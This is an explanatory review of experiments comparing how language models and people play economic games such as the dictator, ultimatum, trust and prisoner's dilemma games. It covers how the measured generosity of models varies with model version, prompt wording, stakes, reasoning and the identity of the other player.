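# Excess Prosociality in Aligned Language Models and What It Means for Detection and Simulation

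## What are the games, and how do people play them?

Excess prosociality is how much more generous, trusting or cooperative a language model's choices are than those of a stated group of people in the same task. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Prosociality means giving up something to benefit others. Researchers mostly measure it in models with short games that economists devised decades ago to find out whether people care about anything beyond their own pay.

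The measurements have two practical uses, and both depend on knowing how people play. If models reliably give more than people do, their choices might help distinguish them from people. Social scientists have also begun to use models in place of human participants, who cost more and take longer to recruit, and a model more generous than the people it replaces would bias the results.

### The rules

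The players are usually strangers who never learn each other's names. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. If the dictator has $10 and gives $3, the dictator keeps $7, the recipient gets $3, and the game ends.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer with $10 offers, say, $4 to a responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other $6. If not, both get nothing.

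In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the investor sends all of $10, the receiver gets $30, and if the receiver then returns $15, both finish with $15. If the investor sends nothing, the investor keeps the $10 and the receiver earns nothing from the exchange. In some versions the receiver also starts with $10, so returning the same percentage can mean returning a different amount.

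In a public goods game, each member of a group (often four people) decides how much of a private sum to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot, for example by 1.6, and shares it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each might get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

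### What a selfish player would do

Standard economic theory assumes that people pursue only their own material gain, and *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) sets out what follows from this in each game. A selfish dictator keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts one cent because it is better than nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers one cent. In the trust game, the receiver gains nothing by returning money, so the investor expects none back and sends none, and both miss out on the tripled money.

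With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 40 cents for each dollar they put in the common pot. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (2 instead of 1). Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

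These predictions assume that everyone else is selfish too. Real people turn down offers they find insulting, so even a thoroughly selfish proposer has reason to offer more than a cent. This makes a $4 offer hard to interpret. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003), describe the common view that proposers combine some taste for fairness with a fear that a small offer will be rejected. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, so that fear disappears. We can therefore treat what a player gives as dictator as generosity and anything more they offer as proposer as strategy. If someone gives $1 as dictator and offers $4 as proposer, the extra $3 is there to get the offer accepted.

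Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, apply this comparison to language models. They argue that a player who reasons strategically to maximize earnings should offer at least as much under threat of rejection as without it. The comparison is less informative for very generous players, because someone who already gives half as dictator has little reason to offer more as proposer. Equal amounts in the two games can therefore mean that the player either overlooked the threat of rejection or was too generous for it to matter.

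### What people actually do

People depart from the selfish prediction in all five games. The best summaries are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate experiments.

The usual reference for the dictator game is Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), which pooled 129 experiments. Lim and Yu report that 36 percent of dictators in those experiments gave nothing and the other 64 percent gave an average of 43 percent of the money, which comes to about 27 percent across all dictators. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a very similar average, about $26 out of $100, in human data from an online platform for classroom experiments. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, with the important exception that people give less when the dictator can also take money from the other player.

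People offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game. Oosterbeek and colleagues gathered 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 percent, with study averages ranging from 26 to 58 percent. Responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers, with rates in individual studies ranging from 0 to 40 percent. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports that the most common offer is an even split and that responders often reject offers below a fifth of the total. Dictators give 27 percent on average, which suggests that strategy accounts for roughly 13 percentage points of the average ultimatum offer. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people in different experiments.

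The trust game has the largest pool of data. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors sent half of their money on average, and receivers returned 37 percent of what they had available. At that rate, an investor who trusts a stranger roughly breaks even. If the receiver starts with nothing, an investor who sends $10, which is tripled to $30, gets back about $11.

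Players in public goods games contribute an average of 37.7 percent of what they have, according to a meta-analysis of 27 studies that Lim and Yu cite. Mei and colleagues report that 45 percent of people on the classroom platform cooperated in the first of five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

Averages don't show how much players differ. Dictators give 27 percent on average, but few give close to that amount. More than a third give nothing, and roughly a fifth split the money evenly. A player who always gave 27 percent would match the human average but behave like very few people. Mei and colleagues found that investors in the trust game on the classroom platform also tended towards one extreme or the other, and one group sent everything they had. Oosterbeek and colleagues call averages "a crude summary of ultimatum game data" and regret that most of the papers they pooled did not report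 the spread of offers.

### What moves the averages

Much of what economists know about these games comes from students. Students made up 94.7 percent of the dictators in Engel's data, and the elderly only 0.7 percent. Yet age had a strong effect. Giving nothing became rarer as people got older, and the most common gift among the few elderly dictators was the entire sum. In the trust game, Johnson and Mislin found that students invest about as much as other people but return less. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the same game with 7,236 people, in representative samples of the general adult populations of six countries. Investors sent 60 percent of their money on average, ten points above the meta-analytic figure, and receivers returned 34 percent. A model that looks generous compared with students may look less so compared with older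 adults, so a finding of excess prosociality means little unless we know who the comparison group was.

Stakes also matter, though they affect responders more than proposers. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that the offered share falls by less than six percentage points from the smallest to the largest sum in their collection, measured relative to national income per head. Responders reject less often when the sum is larger. The best-known test of very high stakes comes from Andersen and colleagues (2011), who ran the ultimatum game with 916 people in villages in northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 rupees, about an hour and a half of local wages, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer low offers.

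That experiment also shows how wording can affect a benchmark. Polachek and colleagues point out that Andersen's team deliberately worded the instructions to elicit low offers, because they wanted to see how responders would react to them. Anyone who compares a model with those villagers is therefore comparing it with people the experimenters had nudged towards low offers.

How a game is run also affects how people play. Dictators give about half as much when even the experimenter cannot see who gave what. Responders in ultimatum games reject offers about 13 percentage points more often when they must name their lowest acceptable offer in advance than when they react to an actual one. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports two trust-game experiments on mobile devices in which investors sent 29 and 38 percent of their money, well below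 the usual half.

Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded every study in which participants played for imaginary money, because they considered hypothetical choices different from paid ones. This exclusion matters for any comparison with language models, whose choices are always hypothetical.

### How a language model plays

A model plays by processing instructions and producing an answer, both as text. Mei and colleagues told two versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, that they had $100 to divide with another player. They then asked, "How would you like to divide the money?" and requested the amount in square brackets so that a program could extract it. Before the game, the model also received a default instruction describing it as a helpful assistant, which people in a laboratory do not get. Nobody paid the model, and there was no real partner to receive a share.

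The researcher can then repeat the same question many times. Mei and colleagues had each chatbot play each role in each game at least 30 times, in separate sessions. Polachek and colleagues asked each model 150 times for every combination of game, stake and starting wealth, for a total of 3,000 answers per model. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions but reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little. They cleared the model's context each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

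The answers can differ because the software chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model assigns to every possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, and at a higher temperature it picks less likely pieces more often.

Thirty answers from one model are therefore a different kind of data from single answers by thirty people. The spread in the human answers reflects how much people differ from each other, while the spread in the model's answers reflects how much one respondent varies. Mei and colleagues suggest that a single person, asked the same question repeatedly, might vary just as little. So a model that splits the money evenly all thirty times is more uniform than a group of people, but may not be more uniform than one person.

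Collecting more answers does not solve this. Three thousand responses can show very precisely how one model behaves with one set of prompts, but they provide no information about the next model. For some purposes, a crowd of people is still the right comparison. Mei and colleagues also note that one chatbot deals with enormous numbers of people, so a habit that would be a harmless quirk in an individual is repeated across a population. A crowd is also the right comparison when a researcher wants a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents and needs its answers to differ about as much as a thousand people's would.

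### Base models and aligned models

Developers build a chat assistant in two main stages. In the first, they train a model to predict the next piece of text in documents, many of them from the internet. The resulting base model has no particular role and continues whatever text it gets in a plausible way. Given the rules of the dictator game, it may state a choice, or it may treat the rules as the start of an exam paper and write the next question. Researchers who want it to play have to phrase the game so that a choice is the natural continuation.

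In the second stage, developers train the base model further to be helpful, harmless and agreeable to its users and makers. The result is called an aligned model. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. Since people can't rank millions of answers, developers usually train a second program to predict the rankings, then adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Aligned" refers to this further training and doesn't imply that the model's values are good.

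Human raters rank outputs such as summaries, conversations and answers to questions. Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained either version of ChatGPT to play economic games in any particular way, and they argue that the training goals do not translate into a clear objective for these games. Researchers therefore have to observe what a model does with an imaginary $100.

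## How much more did the early chat models give?

The first studies to have chat models play these games used models released between late 2022 and mid-2024. Developers have since replaced all of them, and current models may play quite differently. The early results still matter because they created the expectation that aligned models are more generous than people.

### ChatGPT against 88,595 people

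In the best-known comparison, Mei and colleagues tested two models from March 2023, a version of GPT-4 that they called ChatGPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 that they called ChatGPT-3. The human data came from nine years of games on the classroom platform, played by 88,595 people in 59 countries, mostly college and high-school students.

As dictator, ChatGPT-4 gave exactly $50 out of $100 every time. ChatGPT-3 gave $35 on average, most often $30 and never less than $20. In other games the gap between models and people was sometimes much smaller:

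| Average choice | People | ChatGPT-3 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave as dictator, out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Sent as investor in the trust game, out of $100 | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Returned as receiver in the trust game, out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Contributed to the public good, out of $20 | $9.00 | $10.30–11.20 across the two models | |
| Cooperated in round one of the prisoner's dilemma | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

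Mei and colleagues published mostly payoffs for the trust and public goods games, but the average amounts given can be calculated from them. In the public goods game, the average contribution works out to $11.20 for ChatGPT-3 and $10.30 for ChatGPT-4.

The models stood out most as receivers. ChatGPT-3 returned three quarters of the money it held, while people returned about two fifths. As investors, the models hardly stood out. ChatGPT-3 sent less than people did, although a caption in the paper states that both models invested more. ChatGPT-4 sent about $2 more than people did, a difference small enough to be chance in 30 sessions. It would have sent less than the representative samples of adults in six countries, who sent 60 percent. But those adults returned only 34 percent, so the models would still have looked generous as receivers.

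Much of the gap in the dictator game comes from people who give nothing. Many people on the platform kept everything as dictator, returned nothing as receiver or contributed nothing to the public good. Neither model ever did any of these. In Engel's data, dictators who gave something gave 43 percent on average. Compared with them, ChatGPT-3 gave rather modestly, and ChatGPT-4 gave only seven percentage points more than they did.

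In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 again offered $50 every time. ChatGPT-3 raised its average offer from $35 to $45 once the other player could refuse, much as people do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned $400 if both cooperated and $300 if both defected, while a lone defector took $700 and left the other with nothing. Against a randomly chosen person from the platform, ChatGPT-4's first-round choices would have earned it an average of $205 and its partner $531, compared with $345 each for two people paired at random. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) also found that a model cooperated more than people. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people in laboratory experiments. It also divided money more evenly than people did in the dictator game.

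### Where the generosity gave out

ChatGPT-4's answers as a responder were harder to interpret. When Mei and colleagues asked for the lowest offer it would accept, it most often said $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would take. Its answers had a second peak at $50. A selfish responder would accept $1, but so would a generous one who was happy for the proposer to keep $99. The $1 answer is therefore consistent with generosity, though it is evidence against a fixed insistence on equal shares. ChatGPT-4 also mostly accepted $1 when told to answer as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 when told to answer as a legislator.

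ChatGPT-4's cooperation was also conditional. When the other player defected in the first round, every ChatGPT-4 session that had begun by cooperating switched to defecting. The punishment was brief, and in the third round ChatGPT-4 cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions even though the partner had defected again. ChatGPT-3 did so in 14 of 30.

The personality results seem to show the opposite. On a 50-item questionnaire, ChatGPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4 percent of human respondents, and ChatGPT-3 higher than only 17.2 percent. Matthew Jackson, one of the researchers, suggested in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* that ChatGPT tended to be helpful but not agreeable, the reverse of an official who refuses a request very politely. The scores are also somewhat unreliable, because about 17 percent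 of ChatGPT-3's replies to the agreeableness items were invalid, and the researchers repeated the questions until they had enough usable answers.

As dictator, ChatGPT-3 gave an average of $35 of the $100. The average rose to $42 when the prompt introduced an observer by adding a sentence in which a game host hands over the money, though the statistical evidence for this effect was weak. Asking the model to explain its choice had a larger and clearer effect, raising the average to $46. ChatGPT-4 gave $50 with or without these changes.

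### Chatbots from five companies

These results all came from one company's models. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the games with leading models from five companies, using versions available in July 2024. It compared 50 valid answers per game from each model with the same human data.

Most of the models split the money evenly, as both dictator and proposer. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 94 percent of its answers and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60 percent, still above the 45 percent for people. The differences were again smaller in the trust and public goods games. The models invested about $50 out of $100, and most contributed about $10 out of $20, only a dollar more than people did.

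As proposer, Gemini often offered $90 to $99 out of $100, far more than it needed to offer to avoid a rejection. Xie and colleagues read this as altruism, but Gemini may have mistakenly stated the share it would keep, in which case it was offering $1 to $10. This second reading is hard to dismiss because Gemini was the least cooperative of the five models in the prisoner's dilemma, and its public goods choices looked more selfish than people's.

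Behaviour also varied between models from the same company. The smallest Llama 3 model made more cautious offers, investments and contributions than a larger version, and cooperated less. A later version of GPT-4 gave a narrower range of answers than earlier versions in most games. The finding that ChatGPT gives half therefore applied to particular versions, even in 2024.

### Generous advice

People ask chatbots what to do more often than they ask them to play games, so Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, as an adviser in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*. They described a player with €10 who wanted a suggestion, and varied the player's age and gender and the model's temperature. They collected 599,244 valid replies across all their experiments.

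The model advised dictators to give €6.44 on average, more than twice the share people usually give. It advised ultimatum proposers to offer €4.13, which is close to what people offer. People give more when the other player can refuse, but the model recommended giving less at every temperature.

The model may have misunderstood the ultimatum game. When asked how much a proposer would have after a €2 offer was rejected, it answered €10 every time. The correct answer is €0. That error could explain why the threat of rejection didn't raise its suggested offers, but not why they fell. Schmidt and colleagues speculate that the model treated the dictator game as an occasion for kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition.

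When advising responders, the model seldom recommended rejection more than 10 percent of the time, even for very unequal offers, and at low temperature it almost never did. In a separate test, the player chose between a fixed division of the €10 and nothing for either side. The model almost never advised against a division that gave the player €1 and the other person €9, but when the player would have received the whole €10, it advised taking nothing in more than 35 percent of replies.

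These results are weaker evidence of excess prosociality than the sample size suggests, because the human figures come from people deciding for themselves, and people might also advise a stranger to be more generous than they would be with their own money. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which the same model played the dictator and gave about as much as people do.

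### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Testing whether a model keeps cooperating with a partner who exploits it requires repeated play. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 between games. They told the models to maximize their long-run points. Constant defection would have earned the most because the program didn't respond to the model's moves, but the models couldn't know this at the start.

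Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40 percent of the time or less, but it cooperated much more once their rate passed 60 or 70 percent. GPT-3.5 adjusted less to its opponents. It cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds with those that mostly defected, and never cooperated fully even with one that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated nearly all the time with the opponent that always cooperated, and less than 30 percent of the time with every other opponent.

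Llama 3 cooperated far less than Llama 3.1, which cooperated perfectly in the comparison of five companies, but the two studies used different models and prompts and measured different things. Fontana and colleagues found that all three of their models rarely defected first, and that Llama 3's choices best fitted a strategy of cooperating until the partner first defects and defecting from then on. A player using that strategy always cooperates in round one, but it defects for most of a 100-round game if its partner defects even occasionally.

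One preliminary test by Fontana and colleagues shows how easily a technical problem can be mistaken for kindness. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 took about 5 to 10 rounds to settle on defection. When the prompt contained the full history of the game, the model then drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last 10 rounds, it kept defecting. They suspect that Llama 2 combined a bias towards cooperation with trouble using long prompts, and they used the shorter history in their main experiment.

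They concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and that Llama 3 was closer to them. The comparison is loose because the human evidence came from earlier experiments in which people played each other under different conditions. More recent work has tried to match the conditions. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) still found that several openly available models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time with changing partners, compared with 28.5 percent for people.

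### The view in 2024

Most researchers who ran these comparisons thought that chat models played within the human range, but towards its generous end and with far less variety than people. ChatGPT-4's choices were typical enough of people to pass a statistical test devised by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, and the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences announced that the chatbot "behaves like humans, only better." In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei called the results "more optimistic than concerning" and thought they should increase trust in chatbots for negotiation and caregiving. Mei was more cautious about product design and policymaking, where the narrow range of the models' preferences could hide real differences between people. Jackson warned that nobody yet knew how stable the behaviour would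 be, or how the chatbots would act in other situations.

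## Do newer models still give more than people?

Some newer models still give more than people, but others don't. In one ultimatum game experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent of the money on average. In another, GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same family, offered 7.5 percent. Models now differ from each other more than early versions of ChatGPT differed from people. The same model can also look generous or selfish depending on how much money is at stake and who the other player is.

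### Ten models and a hint to offer little

The closest comparison with people comes from Polachek and colleagues, who gave ten models the instructions that Andersen's team had used in villages in northeast India. They kept the villagers' four sums, which ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added one of 200,000 rupees. Unlike the villagers, the models also played a dictator game, with slightly altered instructions. The table shows the average share each model gave or offered across the villagers' four sums.

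| Player | Gave as dictator | Offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| Villagers | did not play | 19% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every sum. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at every sum, and the other four models offered more at some sums and less at others. These counts match the paper's abstract and detailed results but conflict with other parts of the paper. One passage lists seven models, including Kimi K1.5, as offering significantly more than people on average, but the summary table puts Kimi's average offer at 6 percent. Two model names are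 also doubtful, because the list of versions tested has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where the rest of the paper has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

Only half of the models generally offered more as proposer than they gave as dictator, as a player who fears rejection should. One was GPT-5.1, which gave 13 percent of 2,000 rupees as dictator and offered 43 percent as proposer, so about 30 points of that offer look like a way to avoid rejection. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 24 percent as dictator, slightly less than the 27 percent that people gave on average in Engel's data. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are better candidates for excess generosity because they gave 39 and 46 percent as dictators, when the recipient could not refuse.

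Some models instead gave less when the other player could refuse. GPT-4 gave almost half as dictator but offered only 23 percent as proposer, and Kimi K1.5 went from 37 percent to 6. Neither selfishness nor fairness explains this. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish a game with a threat of rejection from one without. The instructions may have contributed, since the ultimatum version contains a long argument that a responder who wants money will accept anything, while the dictator version only points out that giving the minimum leaves the dictator with the most.

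The villagers had received the same hint to offer little, so they are a fairer comparison for these models than the usual human average. But a model can count as generous here just because the hint affects it less.

The wording probably explains part of DeepSeek-R1's result too. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. As dictator, it gave nothing in almost every answer. But it gave 28 percent, about the human average, when Li and Shirado (2025) used neutral instructions in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Polachek and colleagues published two samples of R1's reasoning as proposer. In both, R1 mentions that people usually offer 30 percent or more, mentions the hint that any positive offer should be enough, and ends up offering 5 rupees out of 20.

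Repeating the instruction to respond as if human generally raised offers. Every prompt began with this instruction, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated it just before the answer. The repetition raised offers by an estimated 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 and lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by 7 points. Opus 4.1's offers went from very close to the villagers' average to about twice that average, though the higher level is near what people offer under ordinary instructions.

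### Offers from 7.5 to 68 percent

Models differed even more when the prompts contained no such hint. Araujo and Uhlig used a few plain sentences to ask six models how they would divide a sum and, separately, what share they would accept. People offer slightly more than 40 percent on average and often reject offers below 20 percent.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
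| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The two smallest models made the highest offers, both well over half. Araujo and Uhlig call this an altruistic mode and suspect that alignment training causes it. The models' stated reasons sounded less altruistic. Many described rejection as the main danger and a large offer as the way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person playing against an AI to keep $1 and give away $9 so that the AI would probably accept. This is poor strategy, because an even split would almost certainly have been enough. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer, so a very high offer could reflect kindness, excessive caution or confusion about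 the game.

GPT-5 mini played close to the selfish prediction. One of its explanations was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so offering 1 percent would bring the highest return. The larger GPT-5.1 offered six times as much in the other experiment, despite the hint to offer little. The two models differ in size, but their prompts also differed, since only Polachek and colleagues told their models to respond as if human. Of the two DeepSeek models, the larger offered less. The full R1 offered 4 percent with the hint, while a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output offered 33 percent without it. In both pairs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

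### How much money is at stake

As the sum grew from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the villagers' average offer fell from 24 to 12 percent. GPT-5.1's fell from 50 to 42 percent, so the gap widened slightly, from 26 to 30 percentage points. The human figure for the largest sum is uncertain because it comes from only 24 proposers.

Most of the other models followed no clear pattern. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers at every step. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9 percent of 20 rupees, 39 percent of 200 and 10 percent of 200,000. As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in all 300 answers for each sum, but it gave exactly 20 percent of 2,000 rupees every time. Engel's figure for people is 27 percent, so a researcher who tested Sonnet 4.5 only with 200 rupees would find that it gave clearly more than people do, while one who used only 2,000 rupees would find that it gave less.

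The models' offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment changed more steadily, though not all in the same direction. Each tenfold increase in the sum, from $10 to $10,000, lowered the average offer by about 13 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 for Mistral and the DeepSeek model. Gemma's offers rose by about 6 points with each step, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that people's offers fall by less than six points in total.

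Polachek and colleagues also tested whether a player's existing wealth affects its offers. In half of the prompts, they told the model that it had 493 rupees before the game began, about the average that some of the villagers had earned in an earlier task. Those earnings made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they had the money. The drop was about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-4o, but only 1 or 2 points for Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Despite GPT-4o's high average offer, it is hard to call the model generous, because it gave less when it had more, a pattern the villagers did not show.

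### Who the other player is

Araujo and Uhlig's results changed most when they told the model whose money it was. Playing for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92 percent. If the other AI would accept shares as low as Llama itself would, that offer gave up 96 percent of what Llama could have earned. When Llama advised a person playing against an AI, it recommended offering an estimated 20 percent. This advice was much thriftier than GPT-3.5's in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment.

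Offers also depended on whether the responder was a person or an AI, but the direction of the effect differed between models. The DeepSeek model offered a person about 27 points more than it offered an AI, and Llama 3.2 3B offered a person 13 points more, while Gemma offered a person 24 points less. If an experimenter describes the other player as a person, one model may therefore offer much more than another, even if both would offer an AI about the same amount.

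Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found that trust can depend on whether a person or a random device controls the outcome, even when both have the same record. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI. Some copies received documents in which users mostly exploit others, and some received documents in which users mostly help. In a trust game with $10, the researchers showed each copy a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The copies trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person with that record, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide the return. The copies trained on helpful users sent an average of $4.30 to the person and $5.40 when the device would decide. In both cases, the other participant kept whatever was not returned, so the models were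 not simply refusing to enrich that participant.

In repeated games, a partner's conduct has the strongest effect on how much models cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with a partner that rewarded cooperation and forgave some defection, but in only 18 percent with one designed to exploit them. The prompt also described some partners' reputations before the first round, and models cooperated 62 percent of the time with those described as cooperative and 42 percent with those described as competitive.

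People in an earlier experiment with the same design also responded to their partner's strategy, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.18 for people, 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Sonnet 4.6. A model that responds this strongly will look far more cooperative than people if the experimenter supplies a kind partner, and it may look less cooperative than people if the partner is hostile.

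### Does reasoning remove the excess?

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini both reason before they answer, and both made very low offers. This fits the simple explanation that models give generously by default and reasoning leads them to the selfish solution. Li and Shirado tested this explanation with four pairs of models, each made up of one model that reasoned at length and one that did not. They ran each model 100 times in six games. Three games let a player give or cooperate, and the other three let a player punish unfair behaviour at a cost to itself.

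The table shows the three games of giving and cooperation, with the result without reasoning first.

| Pair | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
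| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off, then on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every figure fell, but whether the models are still more prosocial than people depends on the game. Li and Shirado had no human players, so the comparison relies on earlier human averages, which are only a rough guide. In the dictator game, all four reasoning models still gave at least as much as the human average of 27 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1 and Gemini Flash Thinking dropped from far above the usual human cooperation rates of roughly 40 percent to far below them, while Claude stayed far above them. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated even without reasoning, so reasoning cannot be the only cause of low cooperation.

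The reasoning models' answers also varied more in some games. GPT-4o split the money evenly in 99 percent of its dictator games. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of its own, which is still less often than people do.

Results were less consistent in the punishment games. In one, a player sees one stranger take points from another and can spend some of their own points to penalize the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. R1, however, punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 in the same game, and as the responder in an ultimatum game it demanded 22 percent, compared with 10 percent for V3. A purely selfish responder would accept almost any offer, so reasoning does not always lead to the selfish solution.

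Most of these pairs also differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, for instance, and trained it differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner test because users can switch extended thinking on and off in the same model. Turning it on lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 points. The drop was much larger when Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to work through a series of steps before it chose in the public goods game. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent. But GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and one five-step list ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so in at least that case the model had given itself a reason to be selfish before it chose.

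A larger drop appears in Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which tested twelve small, openly available models. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma from 100 percent to 1 percent. But reversing the order of the two options, with the same wording and payoffs, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so a sharp fall after a prompt change doesn't prove that reasoning made the model selfish. The only model of the twelve that had been trained to reason cooperated in 73 percent of rounds, well above the 20 to 50 percent typical of people.

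Reasoning can remove the excess in some models and games, but not reliably. It can also lead other players to cooperate less. In Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o gradually cooperated less as it saw its partners contribute little, and the group's overall cooperation rate ended below half. o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these groups because it profited from the others' contributions. A model that looks very generous alone or with copies of itself may therefore give less after a few rounds with less generous partners.

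### How recent is the evidence?

Although published in 2026, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) compared 104 people with five older models, each of which answered as a series of people with assigned traits. The people and models rated how willing they would be to help, donate, volunteer or cooperate on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.9, above the human average of 4.2. GPT-4o was very close to people at 4.1, while DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3 model were below them. No one had to give anything, so the ratings measure stated intentions rather than giving, but they show that even among these older models, not all exceeded people outside money games.

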